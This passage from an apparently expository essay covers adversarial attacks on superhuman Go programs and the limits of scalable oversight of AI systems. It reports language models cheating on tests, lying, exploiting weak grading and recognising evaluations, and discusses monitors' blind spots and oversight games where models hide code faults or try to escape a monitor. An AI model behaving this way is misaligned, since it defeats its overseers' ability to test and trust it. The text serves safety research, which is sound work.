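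Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised the success rate considerably, and stating a false one lowered it. A model that encounters a warning in a test might, for example, treat the test as a measure of persistence and continue when it should stop. Signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't by themselves show which way its test results are wrong.

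The experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this, but the wording of the prompt may explain the result. In one task with a planted opportunity to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked more like Hsu and Arnesen's statement of the objective than like a bare announcement of a test. The results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and the comparison covers only one task.

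Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the benchmark's tasks. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws nobody had planted as a trap. In peralice's judgment, it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated three times as often on the benchmark. The benchmark may therefore have measured how well Fable 5.2 recognizes a trap.

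#### What rewinding can do about it

Testers could start from saved conversations in which a model was doing real work, instead of inventing a scenario. Everything before the branch would then be ordinary use, so it wouldn't look like a test. The tester would still have to simulate everything after the branch, and a model might detect the change.

An auditor could also rewind whenever the target mentions that it may be in a test. This would remove such remarks from the conversations but might not solve the problem, because it would keep any branch in which the model recognized the test without saying so. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes silently. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

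A test that finds no failures is therefore hard to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explaining that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to settle whether they had with ordinary tests before release, because an answer would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

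## What resets contributed, and what superhuman strength did not prevent

Among the victims tested so far, only the Go programs were clearly superhuman and also lost whole games from the normal starting position. The table compares them with the other cases. "Yes" in the last column means the failure can arise from a normal start or an ordinary situation, without the tester arranging the position by hand.

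| Victim | Strength | Use of resets | Judge | Access needed | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker programs | Among the best of 2013–2016 | Replay, edited private cards | Chips won | Betting probabilities for any hand | Yes |
| AlphaZero copy (Go) | Professional, perhaps superhuman | Replay, branching | Rules | Network queries | Yes |
| KataGo, pass attack | Top European player (no search) | Replay, branching | Rules | Network queries | Yes |
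| KataGo, cyclic and gift attacks | Superhuman | Replay, branching | Rules | Network queries | Yes |
| Go programs, added stones | Strong, perhaps superhuman | Editing | Stronger engine | Moves and win estimates | Not shown |
| KataGo, endgame problems | Superhuman with enough search | Chosen positions | Exact solver | Moves | Not shown |
| Leela Chess Zero | Superhuman | Editing | Its own consistency | Win estimates | Not shown |
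| Simulated car and humanoid | No human comparison | Chosen starts | Crash or fall | Simulator, training records | Yes |
| TiZero (football) | Best program for its game | Archive, editing | Results of other teams | Simulator, other teams | Not shown |
| NHL 26 goalkeeper | Ordinary game character | Replay | Goals, then a person | Repeated play | Yes |
| Robot-arm models | No human comparison | Archive, editing | Task success | Simulator, network activity | Plausible scenes |
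| GPT-4o-mini | Far behind leading models | Archive, branching | Alarm rules | Conversation and tools | Some, probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | Leading model | Rewinding | Another model | Conversation, invented tool results | Unclear |

No row combines a clearly superhuman victim, an archive of saved states and a failure an opponent can cause. The adversaries that beat KataGo replayed whole games and branched in their lookahead, but never returned to a position from an earlier game. Testers who kept archives studied football-playing agents, robot arms and a small language model. Testers who edited Go and chess positions found real mistakes by very strong programs, but didn't show that an opponent could steer a program into those positions.

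### Which comparisons isolate the resets

Measuring what a reset contributes requires two searches that differ only in the reset, but most published comparisons vary something else.

Several studies compare a guided search with an unguided one. Using a predictor, Uesato and colleagues made the humanoid fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 when they chose starting poses at random. Lan and colleagues searched edited Go positions 155 times faster than brute force. In both studies, the slower search could set the starting state just as freely, so the speedup came from the guidance. The humanoid result also suggests that choosing the starting state helps little without guidance.

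The football experiment comes closer to answering the question. Samvelyan and colleagues' search outperformed an otherwise identical search that drew fresh situations instead of building on stored ones, which is good evidence that returning to stored situations helps. But nobody has compared the agent under attack with human players, and the situations the search found may never arise in a match.

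*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that an adversary trained against KataGo after nine rounds of defense won 81 percent of its games with its usual lookahead, but 13 percent when it played straight from its network, without looking ahead. Branching during lookahead therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the adversary's wins.

That drop combines two effects, because each branch uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Switching off the lookahead therefore removes both the branches and the model of the victim. A cleaner test would keep the branches and predict the replies with a different network. The 13 percent is also hard to interpret because the adversary's network learned from games it played with lookahead, so its weights already included some of what branching contributed.

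More branching doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that their original cyclic adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits per move, or from averaging the predicted replies over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default. They suggest that the adversary's strategy doesn't need deep lookahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary's search wrongly models KataGo as replying without looking ahead, so a deeper search may only extend lines of play that won't happen.

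Learning clearly mattered. Simple scripts beat KataGo fairly often when it could be tricked into passing, but Wang and colleagues report that none of their scripts worked well after KataGo was defended against that mistake. The trained adversary won every test game against the same defended network when KataGo played without search. This comparison shows that the cyclic attack takes some skill, but not which parts of the training produced that skill.

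No experiment trained the KataGo adversary without resets, so we don't know how much they contributed to its success. The adversary also had a 28-stage curriculum, a large amount of compute and unlimited queries to KataGo's network, and any of these may have been necessary. The curriculum is a strong candidate, because an adversary beat the AlphaZero copy in most games only if it had first trained against easier versions.

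Researchers could settle much of this with three training runs that use the same number of queries to KataGo's network. In the first, the adversary would play without lookahead. In the second, it would branch as the published adversary did. In the third, it would also keep an archive of promising positions and start some games from them. The compute each run needed to reach a 50 percent win rate would show how much branching and saved positions help. Replaying is harder to remove, because an adversary that never plays the same victim twice has no fixed weakness to learn.

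Whatever resets contributed to finding the cyclic attack, using it doesn't require them, because people have won with it without a computer's help.

### Why KataGo's strength should have protected it

Before the attacks on KataGo, there were good reasons to think that such a strong program would be hard to exploit. The argument goes like this:

1. Go is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If an opponent can punish a mistake, the mistake costs games, and training to win should remove it. Image classifiers can lose ordinary accuracy when developers train them to resist attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind.
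2. Mathematicians have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.
3. Self-play can go in circles in games like rock-paper-scissors. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so that the better player more reliably beats the worse one.
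4. A program far above human level should therefore have left the circles behind. Its self-play should also have found any weakness that is easy to find.

Wang and colleagues' results contradict the claim that circles disappear at high skill. Their adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. The claim could still hold among players who are all strong, since the adversary is a poor player by ordinary standards. But a developer who wants a guarantee needs the claim to hold against weak players too, because a real attacker may be bad at Go.

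The convergence proofs are still correct, but KataGo's training doesn't meet their conditions. In the classic version, each player repeatedly finds an exact best response to the average of its opponent's past play. KataGo instead trains a network of limited size on a limited number of games against recent versions of itself.

Training to win does put pressure on exploitable mistakes, as the first step says, but the pressure can be extremely weak. Suppose that a large ring in real danger appears in one ordinary game out of 1,000, which is the upper end of Wu's estimate. Now take two copies of KataGo, one of which has been cured of its ring errors, and suppose that the cured copy wins every game with such a ring and half of the rest. Its overall win rate is

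0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 50.05 percent.

That is a lead of about a third of a point on the usual rating scale, whereas KataGo is more than 600 points above the best human. A tester would need nearly four million games to distinguish the two copies with 95 percent confidence. Yet the copy that still has the weakness loses almost every game to the cyclic adversary.

A flaw that ordinary opponents trigger in a share q of games can lower a program's win rate against them by at most q. An opponent who can trigger it at will may lower the win rate to nearly zero. Average performance therefore limits the harm a weakness does in ordinary use, but not the harm a determined opponent can do with it. Rings of this kind are also rare in top-level human play. In the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu says that a notable case comes up only every few years in professional tournaments and league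 games, and usually makes the news in the Go world.

KataGo's strength gave it some protection. It had been in public use for years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attacks.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes measuring this protection by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. For a win rate of 50 percent, this minimum can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, because a second copy would win half its games. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights needs no training compute to reach that rate. Researchers can only find upper limits on the minimum, since an attack that needs less compute may always exist. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, the upper limit is about 9 percent of its training compute, based on an adversary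 that won three games out of four at 4,096 visits.

### What "superhuman" means

The discussion *Go has been un-solved* began with a post arguing roughly that KataGo shouldn't be called superhuman if people can beat it reliably. Readers objected to the title because a game is "solved" only when the result of perfect play is known, and Go's is not. The poster had meant that computers were no longer safely ahead of people, and later changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

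One commenter had also called the original framing misleading because people were winning with a strategy that another program had found using a lot of compute. The post's author compared this to a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his openings and then beats him. In the author's view, the player has still beaten Carlsen, even if the idea came from the computer.

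The commenter replied that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. The post's author answered that a person can't memorize millions of lines of play. The computer has to supply something short enough to learn, and the player has to apply it in new positions, which is a large part of playing chess well.

KataGo beats people who play normally and loses to people who know the attack. It is still unsettled which opponents a program must beat to be called "superhuman". Adam Gleave of FAR AI said in 2024, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that his team had begun to write "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

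These phrases are better than "superhuman" alone, but "typically" depends on who is playing. A strategy that nobody knew in 2021 is now public. If enough people used it, KataGo's average result against people would fall, even though its play hadn't changed.

Every defended version of KataGo failed a stricter standard, which *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* calls *human-robust*. A program fails if an onlooker who knows everything could find moments to hand its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. A program that passes performs better at its worst than people usually do.

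The word "intentionally" excludes habits that would stop a cyclic attack only by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves by rushing to capture stones that can't escape anyway. They would lose this protection as they improved and learned to leave such stones alone.

The standard also has to specify which opponents it covers. Otherwise, an opponent that beat every program but resigned whenever it detected a human move would make any program look worse than a person.

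Nobody has run the same test on a person, because researchers can't freeze a professional player and replay a million games against them. Human players may therefore have hidden weaknesses too. The LessWrong post's author expected a search against Carlsen to find flaws, but only ones that another top grandmaster could exploit. That is plausible, since people learn from their defeats and the cyclic attack is easy to spot once it has worked, but no one can run the experiment to check.

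### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, a head start worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns.

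Shin lost the first game heavily. In the second, he tried to protect his head start with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs, because it settles a large area early and leaves the opponent less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, although he said afterward that at one stage he had thought he was losing. He won the last game by 11.5 points after a quiet contest over territory, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes.

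These wins are evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength but not about its exploitability. At the start of the third game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99 percent. If that is right, even a perfect player in KataGo's place would lose to perfect play. With a loss scored as −1, the value of the game for KataGo is then −1, and no opponent can make its result any worse. Its exploitability from that position is therefore zero, however well it plays.

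The match helps measure the gap between KataGo and the best human player, who can compete with it when given two stones and far more time. Three games don't measure the gap precisely, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. Shin said he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*).

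The cyclic attack's success hardly depends on this gap. Shin needed a head start of two stones, while Wang and colleagues' Go expert gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won with the attack. Capturing a large ring can swing the score by more than 100 points, so a difference of 17 points hardly matters. Other people had already beaten KataGo with this attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

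The report in 羊城晚报 also suggests why ordinary opponents seldom discover such weaknesses. When KataGo leaves an unsettled group undefended, its reputation discourages strong players from starting a fight, because they can be nearly certain that it has a reply ready. They are usually right, but the cyclic attack works in the rare case where KataGo ignores a group because it has misjudged the danger.

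### Whether Go is typical

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was much further above human level than programs in most other fields, and Go rewards players for exploiting each other's mistakes. An attacker has only a limited number of legal moves each turn, whereas a language model accepts almost any text. After the first cyclic attack, KataGo's developers also knew which weakness to repair. If exploitable flaws survive under these conditions, it is reasonable to expect them in other AI systems.

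Earlier, in 2020, Gleave and others trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play. Those humanoids performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. The attacks on KataGo show that great skill doesn't remove such weaknesses, at least in Go. In poker, programs designed to approach an equilibrium still lost heavily to a simple adversary.

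However, the comparison with other fields is dated. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models were still below human level at many tasks, and those models have improved greatly since.

Go programs may also be especially vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A Go game gives an opponent a hundred moves or more to prepare a trap, and a single capture can then decide the result. Every superhuman program that lost to these attacks learned by self-play with tree search, so the evidence covers many programs but only one game and one family of training methods. None of the chess tests described earlier trained an adversary to beat a strong program from the normal starting position, so it is unknown whether chess programs have a comparable flaw.

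Attackers may also have a harder time outside games. KataGo's network is public, so an attacker can keep working against the same version indefinitely. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can limit queries, watch for repeated attempts, block users and change the model. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* recommends defenses of this kind for Go, but nobody has yet tried them against these adversaries.

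Gleave argued in Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that make chatbots give out information they were trained to withhold. Go is easier to defend in most of the ways listed above, but the argument isn't decisive, because a company can use defenses that a frozen Go program can't.

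KataGo also fails differently from a jailbroken chatbot. It loses because it misjudges the position, whereas the chatbot may interpret the request correctly. The Go attacks are good evidence that high average performance doesn't establish safety against determined opponents. They are much weaker evidence about how common such flaws are in other systems, or how hard they are to repair. Attacking a superhuman chess program, or a program trained to approach equilibrium in a large game, would test how far the result extends.

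## Can a weaker overseer find a stronger agent's flaws?

The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games published on FAR AI's *Human games* page. A weak player therefore exposed a serious flaw in a far stronger one, which may encourage people who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

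*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as both understanding a process and exercising control over it, so exposing a flaw is only part of oversight. An overseer has to find a failure, recognize it as a failure, understand how it arises, and repair the agent. People have done the first three with the cyclic attack, but they have not repaired the agent.

### Finding and recognizing a failure

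The KataGo adversary was weaker than its victim at Go, but it had unlimited attempts against a frozen KataGo, queries to KataGo's network and a large amount of compute. A tester can therefore make up for a lack of skill with attempts, access and compute. The experiment doesn't show what a weaker overseer could find in only a few tries.

The adversary also needed some skill, because none of the simple scripts that Wang and colleagues tried worked well when KataGo used at least four visits.

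The failure was easy to recognize because the rules of Go decide who won and anyone who can count can check the score. Lan and colleagues had no final score for their edited positions, so they counted an example as a failure only if a much weaker verifier, such as an amateur player, could confirm that the added stones were meaningless and that the program's next move was wrong. This definition is meant to limit the search to mistakes that the overseer can see. They note that such examples are harder to find when the verifier is weaker. Amateur players who checked a sample confirmed that 90 percent of the examples led the program to an obviously inferior move. In the rest, the mistake may have been too subtle for an amateur to see, or the engine that judged the examples may have been wrong.

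Many tasks have neither a score nor a stronger engine. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether leading language models could judge the design of machine-learning experiments. Each model compared two research proposals that differed only by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their answers. They also favored proposals that were conventional, specific and open about their procedures, even when those features contained the flaw. Real review is harder, because a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and the reviewer has no clean copy to compare it with.

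### Learning the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the KataGo team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. He then played it without help from a computer:

1. Set up a small group and lure the program into surrounding it, so that the program's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger.
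4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo detected the threat only around move 210, when it could no longer save the ring, and resigned.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or computer, virtually every time. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games.

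These wins depend little on ordinary strength at Go, since even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start in his match against KataGo. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5 percent of his moves match its recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Studying a program's best moves may not reveal its weaknesses, because its own games seldom reach the positions where it fails.

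Ke Jie, a Go player with eight world titles, lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017 and once doubted that he could beat it even with three extra stones. In August 2026 he said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing dumb, as 三言财经 (2026) reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. By his account, researchers set a very weak program against a strong one, and people then found that they could win the same way, using chaotic moves that gradually wear the program down, even after giving it nine stones. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this flaw.

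The nine stones match Pelrine's result, but the failed scripts show that chaotic moves alone are not enough. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible because David Wu found that several similar programs misjudge rings. Outsiders can't test it because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

Pelrine also tried to copy the attacks on later versions of KataGo and on the transformer-based program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives these results:

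| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won without much difficulty |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, specialized shape | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of the cyclic attacks |

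The gift attack is hard for a person to carry out because KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the mistaken move there, but not enough to find the consequences. The trained adversary can probably balance KataGo's search across the board more precisely than a person can. A cyclic attack, by contrast, works better the less KataGo searches around the ring.

Pelrine's win with the specialized shape also shows that a person can use an attack without fully understanding it. His decisive move threatened the ring while serving another natural purpose, which may be why KataGo didn't defend against the threat. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this trick. It may exploit subtler blind spots, or its strategy may have a component that the researchers haven't identified.

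People understand the attack well but have not found a way to fix the weakness. They can easily teach a novice to defend against it, yet every program given a defense still lost to a newly trained adversary.

### The case for a replay advantage

An overseer who can save and restore an agent seems to have a lasting advantage over it, because only the overseer remembers earlier attempts. The agent also has to act correctly every time, since the overseer needs to find only one failure. If the agent starts failing half as often, the overseer can compensate by running twice as many attempts. On this argument, oversight could keep up with increasingly capable agents for as long as the overseer has enough computing power.

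The argument assumes that the overseer notices the failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts and the overseer runs 10,000, which produces about ten failures. If the overseer has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing them all is under 1 percent. Suppose instead that the overseer can't see half of all *kinds* of failure, and that this agent fails in only one way. The chance of missing every failure is then about 50 percent, and running more attempts would not reduce it.

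*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a blind spot shared by nine language models that served as monitors. In the easiest version of the test, the only sign of a problem was a mismatch of types, which a 20-line program could detect every time. The models averaged 60.9 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50 percent, and the best reached 70 percent. More capable models did not do detectably better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Telling the models what to compare closed more than half of the gap, which repeating the original test would not have done.

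Replays also create work for whoever judges them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases accumulate. Sending this reviewer more cases improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, because the tired reviewer starts approving dangerous actions. The model assumes this fatigue and is not based on measurements of real people. Still, a reset search can produce thousands of suspicious branches, far more than a person can read carefully, so the tester needs an automatic filter, which may have blind spots too.

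#### Agents that change or recognize a test

The replay advantage also requires the agent to stay the same between attempts. A developer can restore an agent's memory with the rest of its state, but an outside tester can't if the memory is on the developer's computers. Updates also change the agent. The gift adversary usually beat KataGo's December 2023 network, but it never beat the June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. Another adversary won 81 percent of its games against the KataGo version it had trained on, but 4 percent against the December 2023 network, even though that network used half as many visits.

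A person's understanding of an attack may carry over better to a different version of the agent. The adversary that builds the larger ring was trained against the May 2024 network, but Pelrine used its idea to beat the December 2023 network. An agent that kept learning during the attack would be even harder to study. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes continued learning as a defense but doesn't test it.

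Restoring an agent to a saved state erases its memory of earlier attempts but doesn't remove its ability to recognize a test. If it recognizes every test and fails only when it believes nobody is watching, no number of replays will expose the failure.

Training can give the advantage of repeated attempts to the agent instead of the overseer. When developers train an agent against a fixed judge, such as a model that scores its answers, the agent makes many attempts while the judge stays the same. The agent keeps what it learns in its weights, so it tends to discover whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

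### How oversight changes as the ability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games. In each, an overseer called the *Guard* faces a *Houdini* that tries to defeat oversight:

- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify a secret opponent by talking and voting.
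- **Debate:** a judge, who is the Guard, hears two models argue for opposite answers and chooses one.
- **Backdoor Code:** a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, and a third model narrates the story and decides the outcome.

Each model received two ratings per game on the scale used in chess, E<sub>G</sub> for its play as Guard and E<sub>H</sub> for its play as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

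1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Houdini rated 400 points above the Guard therefore wins ten games for every one it loses. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved a model's play as Guard more than its play as Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it improved play as Houdini more, but only because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the Guard.

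An overseer may do better with help from intermediate models. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the general ability gap is 400 points, each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and the first Guard has an even chance of stopping the final Houdini directly. Dividing the gap into two steps raises the chance of success at each step to 76 percent, so both succeed with probability 0.76², or about 58 percent. With three steps, the overall chance is about 56 percent, so two steps are best.

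The table shows the projected success rates when the Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and the overseer uses the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Oversight offers little protection at this gap in any of the four games, and the projected rates fall further as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results of longer chains from fitted lines. They also instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and their models were from 2025 or earlier, far behind today's.

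The Guard cannot return to an earlier point and try again in any of these games, so the success rates measure oversight without replay. A Guard with a 10 percent chance of catching the Houdini in each of 20 independent attempts would catch it at least once 88 percent of the time, but this would help only if the Guard could tell its correct accusations from its false ones.

In real use, repetition can work against the overseer. If the overseer has a probability p of losing control on each critical occasion, and any loss is permanent, the chance of still having control after k occasions is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If p is 10 percent, that chance falls below one half after seven occasions.

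#### Checks that depend less on ability

An overseer may be better at judging a much stronger agent if it can check the facts independently. *FormalJudge* (2026) found that ordinary language-model judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents grew larger. Its method uses a model only to extract individual facts from the agent's record. A logic solver then works out whether those facts satisfy the rules. With this help, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) accurately judged agents with 72 billion. As in Go, much of the judgment comes from applying fixed rules. The method needs precisely stated rules and a record that contains the relevant facts.

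An overseer doesn't always need to be more capable than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect errors in another's answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, a checker of the same size from a different model family worked as well as a much stronger one. On open trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, which makes sense if the errors come from missing knowledge.

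People can also combine their judgment with a model's. In 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without its help.

### What access testers need

The successful searches used more access than an ordinary user has. For a privately held agent, only the developer can provide most of it:

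- A fixed version that stays available after the test, so that testers can repeat a failure and check a repair.
- Permission to save and restore the agent's complete state, including its memory and tools.
- A large number of queries, without the limits that a company might use to stop attackers.
- Outputs that can guide a search, such as the probabilities of different actions. Pelrine had only the adversary's game records and needed over 20 attempts to copy one attack, while the adversary could query KataGo's network throughout.
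- Weaker and earlier versions of the agent. The KataGo adversary needed them for its curriculum, and Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier versions to predict where their simulated humanoid would fall.
- Records of what the agent actually did, so that the judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

Denying this access to testers may not keep attackers out. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from games against KataGo and then used it on Leela Zero, without seeing either program's weights or move probabilities. Others have used cyclic attacks to beat FineArt, whose code Tencent has not released. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and transfer it to a closed one. A company that restricts testing could therefore miss a weakness that outsiders already know how to exploit.

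Overseers also have to use their access to run tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that organizations capable of oversight may still skip it because of cost or negligence.

### Why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence

Adam Gleave recalled that his team considered cancelling the training run that found the cyclic attack. They doubted it would succeed, but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply. If they had stopped the run, a long, compute-intensive search would have found no sign of the weakness.

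How much an empty search should reassure a tester depends on how likely it was to find a flaw that exists. Suppose a tester initially believes there is a 90 percent chance that an agent has a serious flaw, and the search would find such a flaw half the time. After the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82 percent.

If the search would have found the flaw 95 percent of the time, the probability would fall to 31 percent.

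Testers seldom know this detection rate, but they can estimate it roughly by running the same search on an agent with a known flaw. For Go, they could use the June 2022 version of KataGo, which is vulnerable to the cyclic attack. If a search can't find that attack, its failure to beat a newer version means little. Success on a known flaw is only a partial check, because an unknown flaw may be harder to find. Timbers and colleagues built an adversary that recovered nearly all of the exact answer in small games, but it won less than a third as much from the poker program Slumbot as a simpler method had.

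Testers who find no flaws should report how many attempts they made, what access and compute they had, how they judged failures, and which known flaws the same search could find.
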